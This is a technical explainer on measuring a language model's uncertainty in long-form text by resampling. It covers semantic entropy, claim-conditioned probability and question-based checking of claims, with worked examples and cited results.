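# Measuring uncertainty in long-form language model outputs by resampling

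## Sampling, meaning and entropy: the background

Resampling, or regeneration, is a way to look for the doubtful parts of a language model's text. The same model regenerates all or part of the text several times with different random draws, and a reader or a program compares the resulting versions, called samples. If an architect's birth year is the same in every sample, the model's answer is at least stable, but if it varies between 1931, 1934 and 1928, the year in the original text was probably due to chance. The method doesn't need an encyclopedia or a set of questions with known answers, so it can be used on topics that have neither. Researchers first developed it for short answers to single questions, where the main ideas are easiest to see.

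### How a model draws a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt together with everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the prefix, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole text s, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

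P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These stay the same at temperature 1, but become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at 2. As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 1. The random seed is the number from which the random number generator starts, and the draws repeat unless it is changed. Many set-ups also exclude the least probable tokens. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at temperature 1 but drew only from the 50 most probable tokens, and from only as many of those as were needed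 to reach 90% of the probability.

One prompt yields many texts because each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw can change the rest of the text, even if the first difference is tiny. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, where in theory every run should produce the same text. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

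The engineers traced that split to the load on the server, not to random sampling. The number of requests that the hardware processes together changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, and the resulting small differences can change which token ranks highest. When the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. Variation of this kind is a poor substitute for proper sampling, because we can learn little about the probability the model assigned to a token from how often rounding errors cause it to be chosen.

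Users cannot always control these settings. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the parameters that have no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone resampling such a model can measure the spread (how much the samples differ in meaning) only at the temperature the company has chosen.

### When different words give the same answer

Queens is part of New York City, so the 992 texts and the 8 do not disagree about where Feynman came from. A program that compared them letter by letter would still find a difference. This is the first obstacle for any method that estimates a model's uncertainty from variation in its outputs. The outputs may vary because the model words the same claim differently or because it makes different claims, and only the second kind of variation bears on whether the answer is right.

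Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put the point in numbers. They started from entropy, the standard measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads over its outcomes:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% and "London" 10%, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If it says "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings of words is still 0.94 nats, although the model now names the right city 90% of the time. Counting the two Paris answers as one outcome lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. Kuhn and colleagues called this entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

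### Computing semantic entropy

The procedure has three steps. The model first answers the same question several times, usually about ten. A program then sorts the answers into groups that share a meaning. Last, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), where P(c | x) is the sum of P(s | x) over all answers s in group c

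Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so in practice the sum covers only the groups that were sampled, with their probabilities rescaled to total one. Farquhar and colleagues also averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens, because otherwise an answer's length alone can make it look improbable. They concede that this correction has little theoretical justification, but it works tolerably well.

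The middle step uses entailment to group the answers by meaning. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as having the same meaning when each entails the other. The test has to take the question into account, because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own but is equivalent to the full sentence as a reply to the question about France. The program goes through the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if it and that first member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none.

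An automatic judge makes these comparisons. Some judges are small models trained on pairs of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). Others are general-purpose language models prompted to do the same job. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model, DeBERTa-large, and checked it against 300 generated answers that they had labelled by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage.

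The remaining mistakes either separate compatible answers, which overstates the uncertainty, or merge different ones, which hides it. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service replied "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put them in separate groups and the entropy was high, though no answer contradicted any other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the same Oxford research group, OATML, gives an example of the opposite mistake. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames, although the question depended on the difference between them.

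There is also a version that ignores token probabilities and only counts. Discrete semantic entropy replaces P(c | x) with the share of the samples that fall into group c. Suppose a model gives an architect's birthplace as Leeds in seven samples out of ten, Sheffield in two and Hull in one, in whatever wording. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

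Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The value of 0.80 is between these extremes because the model answers Leeds most often but also gives other answers.

The discrete version matters because many companies do not reveal token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues devised it because GPT-4's were unavailable when they ran their experiments, and they found that it performed about as well as the full formula. More recently, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message indicating that token probabilities are not available for the company's reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

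Counting is biased, though, because ten samples may miss some of the answers the model would give, and missing answers add nothing to the sum. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the discrete estimate from a few samples with the full formula on 100 samples, and found that the discrete estimate is too low on average at the usual sample sizes. They borrowed a remedy from ecology, where biologists face the same problem when they count species from a small catch. The number of species seen exactly once indicates how many remain unseen. In the birthplace example, Hull is the only answer that appears just once among the ten samples, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The standard ecological correction multiplies each share by 0.9 and divides each term by the chance that a group of that size would appear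 at all among ten samples. This raises the estimate from 0.80 to about 1.00 nats.

McCabe and colleagues' version of this correction came closer to the 100-sample value than the plain count did for all five models and four datasets they tried. On biomedical questions, which often have several acceptable answers, it cut the mean squared error from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8. Another remedy is to vary the number of samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a rule for sampling until the entropy estimate is precise enough, so that easy questions need fewer samples than hard ones.

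The amount of computing required is a reasonable concern with any of these methods. OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer, counting both the extra samples and the comparisons between them.

### Confabulation and consistent error

People use the word hallucination for almost any fluent output that is false or that lacks support in the material supplied to the model. Farquhar and colleagues thought this category was too broad to be useful because it combines failures with different causes. They focused on confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed could have changed them. Their example is sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on the mutant protein KRAS G12C. When asked for the drug's target under identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly answers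 G12C and sometimes confabulates G12D, which is a different mutation.

A consistent error is a false claim that the model repeats in nearly every sample, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. Ten samples that repeat a misconception form a single group with an entropy of 0, as do ten samples that repeat the truth. Semantic entropy therefore cannot detect consistent errors. Its inventors exclude them from the method's scope, along with systematic failures of reasoning and false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward.

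The entropy score applies to the question rather than to any one answer. When a model's sampled answers are split between G12C and G12D, the correct answer has the same high entropy as the wrong one. A high score is a warning that the model might answer differently if asked again, but it does not identify which answer is false. A user who discards every high-entropy answer will therefore discard some correct ones.

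### Ranking answers and reading off probabilities

Researchers usually measure how well such a score separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score, or a lower entropy, than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose three correct answers have entropies of 0, 0.3 and 0.8, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 1.2. The correct answer has the lower entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

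Only the order matters here. Calibration is stricter. It requires, for example, that 80% of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested for calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, which would be 0.7 in the birthplace example. They found that base models, which have only learned to predict the next token in large collections of text, are well calibrated in this sense when they answer directly. This held across four datasets and for models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

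Their explanation is based on the training objective. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that turn out right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by moving some probability away from those answers, and training should make such a simple improvement. However, this works only if the model already has information about which answer it is likely to reach before it starts writing that answer.

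Two common practices break the calibration. One is instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The other is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, so the answer is hard to predict at the start. Most models now in use are instruction-tuned, and many rely on chain-of-thought. Agreement among seven of ten samples should therefore not be read as a 70% chance that the answer is right. The ranking of answers may still be informative, since a score can overstate confidence in every answer and still rank them correctly.

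### The short-answer experiments

Kuhn and colleagues got the first results with OPT, a family of open base models from Meta, on about 8,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and CoQA. With the largest model they used, at 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 groups when the model's answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Detection was best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5, as low settings produced near copies and high settings produced less accurate answers.

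Farquhar and colleagues then ran the larger test that the method is known for. They tested six instruction-tuned models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral) on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic, for a total of 30 combinations. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld the passages that come with some of the sets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. For each question, the model wrote ten one-sentence answers at temperature 1 to estimate the entropy, plus one at temperature 0.1 that counted as its actual answer. GPT-4 graded the actual answer against the reference.

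Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Plain entropy, computed from the probabilities of the word sequences without grouping them by meaning, had an AUROC of 0.691. The entire gain of about 0.1 comes from treating paraphrases as agreement. Two other methods scored about the same as plain entropy. One showed the model its own sampled answers and used the probability it then gave to the main answer being true, which scored 0.698. The other was a classifier trained on the model's internal states, which scored 0.687 and did even worse on questions unlike those in its training set.

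The experiment counted every wrong answer as a target, including consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot detect, so the paper treats 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations alone. This inference is reasonable if the grading is sound. The result also suggests that a good part of all wrong answers from models of that generation were arbitrary.

More recent results for semantic entropy are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods in the same way on four newer models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66. Perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer, scored higher on all four models (0.67 to 0.76), as did a method that checks the main answer against each sample in turn (0.63 to 0.74). These results are not directly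 comparable with those from 2024, because Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice tests. They still show that the older average does not hold for every model and every kind of question. The higher scores from checking the main answer are also consistent with the weakness noted above, that entropy describes the question and does not depend on which answer the model finally gave.

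### Why a paragraph is harder

In all these experiments, each answer stated one thing, and two answers either shared a meaning or did not. A paragraph makes many claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately. Suppose two short biographies of the same architect both give Leeds as the birthplace and mention a town library, but one gives the library's opening year as 1962 and the other as 1964, and only the first mentions a marriage. Neither biography entails the other, so the two-way test puts them in separate groups even though they agree on some claims.

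Ten such biographies would probably fall into ten groups, giving an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. The entropy would be the same whether the versions differed in a single date or the model had invented a new life each time. Because it is one value for the whole paragraph, it also would not show that the birthplace stays the same across samples while the library's date changes.

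## Regenerating one sentence, and why its subject changes

An obvious way to find the doubtful parts of a paragraph is to score it one sentence at a time. A program keeps the text before a sentence and has the model rewrite that sentence, perhaps ten times, stopping each sample where the sentence ends. It computes the semantic entropy of the samples as it would for ten short answers. Then it restores the original sentence and moves on to the next one.

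Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, represent all the texts a model could write as a tree. Each node is a partial text, and each branch carries the probability of the next token. Keeping a prefix excludes every text that doesn't begin with it, and regeneration samples repeatedly from the rest. They ask researchers measuring uncertainty to state which parts of the process stay fixed and which vary. Here the prefix stays fixed, including any mistakes in it. If the third sentence of a biography wrongly places an architect's childhood in Yorkshire, most samples of the fourth sentence may name a Yorkshire birthplace, and their agreement will partly reflect the earlier error.

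### Doubt about order and doubt about facts

Farquhar and colleagues considered this procedure for biographies written by GPT-4 but rejected it because the regenerated sentences often covered different topics, such as the person's family one time and profession the next. The model was "uncertain about the right ordering of facts, not about the facts themselves". They compared this to the problem that semantic entropy was designed to solve, where harmless differences in wording, rather than topic, are mistaken for uncertainty. They instead turned each claim into questions and had the model answer those.

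It helps to have names for the two things that can vary. The aspect of a sentence is the question it answers about its subject, such as birthplace or profession. Its value is the answer it gives, such as Leeds or architect. If each sentence has one aspect and one value, the chain rule of entropy splits the total uncertainty in two:

H(aspect, value) = H(aspect) + H(value | aspect)

The rule holds because the probability of a given aspect and value is P(a) × P(v | a), and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The last term is an average over the aspects, weighted by how often each one comes up:

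H(value | aspect) = Σ P(a) H(value | aspect = a)

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses the same rule to split the total uncertainty of whole texts into uncertainty about length and uncertainty about content once the length is known. For regenerated sentences, semantic entropy measures the total uncertainty, but only H(value | aspect) is relevant to whether a fact is right.

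Suppose that a program regenerates a sentence about an architect ten times. Five samples say that she had two children, three that she designed libraries and two that she studied in Sheffield. All ten could be true. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats

All of this entropy is H(aspect), and H(value | aspect) is 0. Now suppose that ten samples of another sentence all give her birth year, with 1931 in five, 1934 in three and 1928 in two. The shares are the same, so the entropy is again 1.03 nats, but now H(aspect) is 0 and all of the uncertainty is about the value. At least five of the samples must be wrong, because she was born in only one year. A program that flags every sentence scoring above 1 nat would flag both sentences, although only the birth year gives reason for suspicion.

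Most real cases would mix the two. If three samples give Leeds as her birthplace, three give Sheffield and four say she was an architect, the total is about 1.09 nats, of which 0.67 comes from the aspect and 0.42 from the value. The even split between birthplaces would contribute 0.69 nats if every sample gave a birthplace, but it contributes less here because only six of the ten do.

### Doubt that never comes up

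That weighting also produces the opposite failure, because uncertainty about an aspect adds less to the total the less often the aspect comes up, and adds nothing if it never does. Suppose the original sentence says that the architect was born in Hull, but all ten regenerations say that she designed libraries. The entropy is 0, so the sentence appears stable, but none of the regenerations mentions her birthplace, so the claim about Hull is untested. The model might name a different town each time if asked where she was born.

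If the model mentions her birthplace at this point in only 5% of draws, the chance that none of ten regenerations mentions it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A low score can therefore mean either that the model repeats the claim or that it writes about something else. The same ambiguity arises when whole regenerated texts leave out a claim.

One response is to label each sample's aspect and measure the spread of values within each aspect. This removes the false alarm about children, libraries and Sheffield, but it leaves few samples per aspect. Only two of those ten samples mentioned where the architect studied. If the model were evenly split between Sheffield and Leeds, two samples would still agree half the time. Getting ten samples on an aspect that comes up in a fifth of samples takes about 50 regenerations.

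Choosing the labels also takes judgement. "She was born in Leeds" and "She was born in 1931" have the same aspect if the label is birth, but different aspects if the labels are birthplace and birth date. The total entropy is the same either way, but under the broad label the difference between the two sentences counts as spread in the value. Sentences that make several claims are harder to label. "Born in Leeds in 1931, she trained as an architect" has at least three aspects.

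Another response is to constrain the regeneration. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a prompt that gives ChatGPT the text so far, plus the subject and relation of the sentence to be regenerated, but not its object. For a biography of Freeman, a professor at MIT, the prompt supplied "He" and "was born" and left ChatGPT to complete the sentence. The regenerated sentence contradicted the original, and both were wrong about his birth. The paper calls plain continuation under-constraining and rephrasing over-constraining. In terms of the chain rule, plain continuation lets both the aspect and the value change, while a faithful rephrasing changes neither and so can't reveal any uncertainty. Supplying the subject and relation keeps the aspect roughly fixed while letting the value vary.

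### Removing the choice of claim from the score

Checking for contradiction is one way to tell whether two sentences have the same aspect. "Born in 1931" contradicts "born in 1934" because both give a birth year, but it neither implies nor contradicts "designed libraries". *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) bases a score on this difference. The score needs no resampling because it uses the probabilities that the model gave to alternative words while writing the original text.

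Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three uncertainties that can affect the choice of a word. The model may have several claims it could make next, such as a year of graduation or a field of study. It may have several wordings for one claim, such as "art" or "painting". Or it may have several values for one kind of claim, such as painting, acting or sculpture. Only uncertainty about the value is a reason to suspect a factual error. Semantic entropy already discounts differences in wording, and they wanted to discount the choice of claim as well.

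Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is the probability of a word's meaning given both the preceding text and the type of claim, which corresponds roughly to the aspect. By the definition of conditional probability,

CCP = P(meaning, claim type | prefix) / P(claim type | prefix)

If each meaning is assumed to belong to only one claim type, the numerator is the probability of the meaning, which is the sum of the probabilities of all words that express it. The denominator is the sum of the probabilities of all words that would continue the same type of claim, whatever value they give.

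To find out which words belong in which sum, the program takes the ten most probable candidates for the word's position. It puts each one into the claim in place of the original word, and an entailment judge compares the result with the original. If the new version entails the original, the program treats the two as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the program treats it as the same type of claim with a different value. If the pair is neutral, the program takes the alternative to be a different type of claim and leaves it out of both sums:

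CCP(word) = Σ P(entailing words) / Σ P(entailing or contradicting words)

The original word counts as entailing itself. Function words such as "of" and "in" automatically score 1.

A worked example appears in the doctoral thesis of one of the inventors, Rubashevskii (2024), *Efficient Active Learning and Fact-Checking via Predictive Uncertainty Quantification*. The open model Vicuna 13b wrote that a woman had earned a "Bachelor of Fine Arts Degree in painting". At the last word, the model gave "painting" a probability of 49%, "1977" 39%, "acting" 7%, "art" 3% and "sculpture" 2%. The judge labelled "art" as entailing the original, "acting" and "sculpture" as contradicting it, and "1977" as neutral. The score is therefore

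CCP(painting) = (0.49 + 0.03) / (0.49 + 0.03 + 0.07 + 0.02) = 0.52 / 0.61 ≈ 0.85

The plain probability of 0.49 overstates the uncertainty about what she studied, because most of the remaining probability went to a year rather than another field. Applying the chain rule to the same five words gives a similar result. If "painting" and "art" count as one meaning, the entropy is about 0.97 nats, of which 0.67 comes from the choice between a field and a year.

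The judge's label for "art" was lenient, since a degree in art need not be a degree in painting. Labelling it neutral would have changed the score only slightly, to 0.49 / 0.58, or 0.84. Unlike semantic entropy, CCP depends on which value the model wrote. If the model had written "acting", and the judge had labelled the other three fields as contradicting it, the score would have been 0.07 / 0.61, or about 0.11.

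A claim usually covers several words. The program multiplies their scores and subtracts the product from 1, so a higher result means more uncertainty:

CCP(claim) = 1 − Π CCP(word)

If every other word in the degree claim scored 1, the claim's uncertainty would be 0.15.

### How claim-conditioned probability performed

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the score on biographies from seven models in four languages. The biographies in each language covered about 100 people, most of them very famous, and each had a limit of 256 tokens in the main set-up. GPT-4 split the texts into atomic claims (claims that cannot usefully be split further) and matched each claim to the words that expressed it. For the main English test, FactScore, an automatic checker, labelled the claims by looking them up in Wikipedia. Human annotators labelled the claims in the other languages.

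The table gives the AUROC of CCP and of the best of four simpler scores. Three of the simpler scores use token probabilities directly, and the fourth comes from asking the model whether the claim is true.

| Model and language | CCP | Best simpler score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b, English | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13b, English | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13b, English | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 |
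| Yi 6b, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13b, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Vikhr 7b, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 |

CCP came first every time, but the margins for Yi and GPT-4 are too small to be very meaningful. Only about 15 of the 200 labelled GPT-4 claims were false. All seven models are now several generations old, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

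The English scores may also be too low, because FactScore's labels agreed with human ones only 77% of the time. On 100 Vicuna claims that people had checked, CCP reached 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best simpler score and 0.72 for FactScore. CCP did better than FactScore even though only FactScore had access to Wikipedia, but only about 30 of the claims were false, so a few different labels could have changed the order.

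Individual cases show both the use and the limits of the score. Vicuna wrongly wrote that Madonna had won 20 Grammy awards. CCP flagged the number, while plain word probability flagged a true claim. The false claim that Marie Stopes died on 20 October 1958 (she died on the 2nd) received an uncertainty of 0.82. But the claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute received 1.0, the highest possible, even though human checkers accepted it.

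Fadeeva and colleagues also varied parts of the method. A judge with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million, but the amount of text the judge was given mattered more. The AUROC for Vicuna was 0.66 when the judge was given only the words of the claim up to the one in question, and 0.59 when it was given the sentence from its beginning, because it then labelled too many alternatives as entailment. None of these tests put the neutral alternatives back into the denominator while keeping everything else the same, so the results support CCP as a whole but don't show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the choice of claim.

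CCP mostly does well in later comparisons when the score covers single claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that CCP was the best claim-level score it compared for every model tested on long answers, and attributed this to CCP being unaffected by wording or the order of claims. An adapted version of CCP reached 0.772 on *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual collection of labelled claims. Current methods did better in English than in other languages on that benchmark because the entailment judges they depend on are stronger in English.

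*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) applied CCP to long scientific answers and got scores near zero whether the answers were right or wrong. This happens because CCP multiplies the scores of individual words, and 200 words that each score 0.98 have a product of about 0.02. In the whole-response version described by *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a single position where much of the probability goes to contradicting words is enough to pull the product towards zero. A long answer is likely to contain at least one such position, so the product has to cover only a single claim.

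### What one set of probabilities can miss

CCP adds little computation because the model writes the text only once. Generating 100 biographies with Mistral 7b took 18.5 seconds, and computing CCP raised that to 20.1 seconds, or 19.1 with the smallest judge. These times exclude splitting the text into claims, which according to *MUCH* at least doubles the total. CCP also needs the probabilities of several alternatives at every word, and OpenAI's interface returned at most five when Fadeeva and colleagues ran their tests. If a model's token probabilities are unavailable, CCP can't be used, but resampling still can because it needs only the finished texts.

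CCP also doesn't generate the text that would follow each alternative. In the degree example, the model might have continued after "1977" by naming sculpture as her field of study. Regenerating the sentence would explore that branch, while CCP discards it once the judge labels "1977" neutral. Herbold and Lemmerich illustrate the general problem with a prompt whose reply begins with either of two words, each with a probability of 49%. Measuring the alternatives along one reply leaves out everything that could have followed the other word.

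Finally, an alternative can be neutral even when it covers the same aspect as the original claim. "She won the Soane Medal" and "She won the Royal Gold Medal" both answer the question of which awards an architect won, but a careful judge would call them neutral because she could have won both. If the model were guessing between the two, CCP would drop the competing medal and its confidence score would be high. The rule works best for questions with a single answer, such as a date of birth, and less well for awards, jobs or published works.

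### Why the next sentence has several possible subjects

Much of the variation in aspect correctly reflects how people's writing varies. Five facts about an architect can appear in 120 orders, many of which make an acceptable biography. One writer may go from her birth to her parents and then her schooling, while another starts with her best-known building. A model trained to predict such texts should spread its probability over several next topics even if it has every fact right. More training on the same kind of text would not remove this spread, because the writers differ in the order they choose.

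In *What Comes Next?* (2023), Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues measured how much people's texts differ when they respond to the same prompt. They explain that people may want to say different things, and may also put the same thing in different words. Their data covered translation, text simplification, storytelling and open-ended dialogue, with at least five human texts for each prompt. They compared pairs of texts by words, grammar and meaning.

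People varied least in translation and simplification, where the source text largely determines what to say. They varied most in dialogue, where a reply can be a question, a request, a joke or a change of subject. Stories resembled each other in grammar but varied almost as much as dialogue in words and meaning. Biography, which was not among the tasks, probably falls in between, since the facts of a person's life limit what a writer can truthfully say but don't determine what the writer says next.

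The tested models did not match this pattern. In translation and simplification, their samples varied less than the human texts. Ten translators put "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while all ten model samples used the same wording. In storytelling and dialogue, the samples varied more than the human texts. When a speaker in one dialogue said they had to take a business call, every human reply was something short like "go ahead", while the model produced long and sometimes incoherent statements. Some of the variation in open-ended text therefore came from the model's flaws rather than from doubt about a fact. However, these were small models such as GPT-2 and DialoGPT, and instruction-tuned assistants behave differently.

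### When the topic is already settled

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that instruction-tuned models largely determine the topic of a reply before the first output token. They used eight prompts that left the topic open, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They drew 50 replies to each prompt at temperature 1 from both an instruction-tuned model and its base model. For every prompt, the instruction-tuned model produced fewer distinct topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies. They call this spread over topics semantic entropy, but it is closer to H(aspect) than to the quantity Kuhn and colleagues defined.

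Two further experiments suggest that the choice affects how the model continues. In one, the researchers wrote the first words of the reply, such as "Haggis is", and measured next-token entropy over the rest. For all eight topics, the instruction-tuned model's entropy was higher after an open request for a food than after a request to describe haggis. The base model's entropy was lower after the open request.

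In the other, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to report whether someone else had written the start of its reply. The researchers replaced the internal results that the model stores for the words of the prompt with those from a prompt about a different topic. In each of the eight cases, at least one timing of the replacement made the model report an inserted opening when there was none. The stored results for the prompt therefore contain information about the intended topic before the reply begins.

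The experiments don't show that the aspect covered by every later sentence is settled in the same way. They tested the start of a reply, where the choice was between foods or sports, and not the order in which a reply about haggis covers its ingredients and its history. The prompts were simple, and some of the experiments used only one model. As separate evidence of planning in mid-text, Asvin G. and Lindsey cite earlier work in which Claude selected the last word of a line of verse before writing the rest of the line. That evidence covers a single line that had to rhyme, a constraint that doesn't apply to the next sentence of a biography.

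In their results, instruction-tuned models with around 70 billion parameters had an average next-token entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text than on other models' answers to the same prompts. A prefix written by another model, or heavily edited by a person, could therefore make the regenerated sentences vary more for reasons unrelated to the facts. Scores from such a prefix are not directly comparable with scores from the model's own text.

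If instruction-tuned models do settle the next aspect early, their regenerated sentences will differ less in subject than the base model's would. H(aspect) will be smaller, and fewer harmless changes of topic will look like doubt. But an early choice of aspect does not make the value more reliable, since a model can mention the architect's birthplace in every sample and still name different towns. It also makes hidden doubt more likely, because when nearly every sample takes up the same aspect, a doubtful claim about another one may stay untested even after 50 regenerations.

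## Fixing the question before asking again

A regenerated sentence can change the topic, so a program can fix the topic beforehand by turning the claim into a question or a sentence with a gap. The model then supplies only the missing value. If this works, H(aspect) falls close to 0, and the remaining spread is in the model's answers about the fact. This method also tests claims about details that seldom appear in plain regeneration, such as the architect's birthplace.

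This works only if the question is worded narrowly enough to keep the new answers on the same subject, but not so narrowly that it contains the answer.

### From one claim to six questions

Farquhar and colleagues designed a method that uses questions to measure uncertainty in paragraphs such as short biographies. A language model first lists the paragraph's factual claims, one sentence each. The researchers agreed with every list GPT-4 produced for their data.

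A model then reads the text up to the claim, followed by the claim, and writes three questions that the claim could answer. The prompt specifies varied questions with short answers and forbids yes-no questions and specific facts from the claim. One batch of three sometimes misses an obvious aspect of the claim, so the program runs the prompt twice and keeps all six questions. If the claim is that an architect designed a library that opened in 1962, the questions might ask what she designed, what kind of building it was and when it opened.

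Next, the model that wrote the paragraph answers each question three times. Its prompt contains the user's request, the text so far and the question. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer in as few words as possible, because GPT-4 otherwise tended to give long, heavily hedged answers. The program adds the original claim to the three answers, groups the four by meaning and computes their discrete semantic entropy. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions. Each claim takes 20 prompts, two to write the questions and 18 to answer them.

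Adding the original claim to the new answers makes the score depend on what is in the paragraph. If the paragraph gives Hull as the birthplace and all three new answers give Leeds, the entropy is 0 for the new answers alone but 0.56 with the original claim included. Including the claim also helps when the model answers a different question from the one intended, because its answers then don't match the claim.

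The model needs to see the text so far to tell who "she" is, but its answers may then build on an earlier mistake, just as regenerated sentences do.

### Refusals and partial matches

GPT-4 often declined to answer, which Farquhar and colleagues had not commonly seen with LLaMA 2, Falcon or Mistral. If the program treated three replies of "unknown" as ordinary answers, it would count them as agreement even though the model had given no answer. The program checks for the phrases "not available", "not provided", "unknown" and "unclear", and if more than half of the answers contain one of them, it assigns the question the maximum entropy. This rule is crude because a badly worded question can also lead the model to reply "unclear", which raises the claim's score for a reason unrelated to the fact.

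Two answers count as sharing a meaning here if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The short-answer experiments used a stricter test, in which each answer had to entail the other. The researchers loosened it because DeBERTa, the small model they used to judge entailment, missed more matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. Under the looser test, "1998" matches "1 October 1998", which removes the false alarm about BSkyB's launch date.

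However, grouping answers by loose matches can depend on their order. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". Both full dates entail the year, so both match it, although they contradict each other. A program that compares each answer only with the first member of a group would put all three in one group if "1998" came first, but would form two groups if a full date came first.

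### How little four answers can show

Four answers can be grouped in only five combinations of group sizes, so each question's entropy has only five possible values. The last column of the table gives these values after the standard ecological correction described earlier, which accounts for answers that the sample missed.

| How the four answers group | Entropy (nats) | Corrected entropy (nats) |
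|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0 | 0 |
| Three agree, one differs | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Two pairs | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| One pair, two others | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| All four differ | 1.39 | undefined |

An entropy of 0.56 can mean that one of three new answers disagrees with the claim, or that all three disagree with it and agree with each other. The second case is much stronger evidence of an error, but both get the same score, which is lower than the score for an even split between two values.

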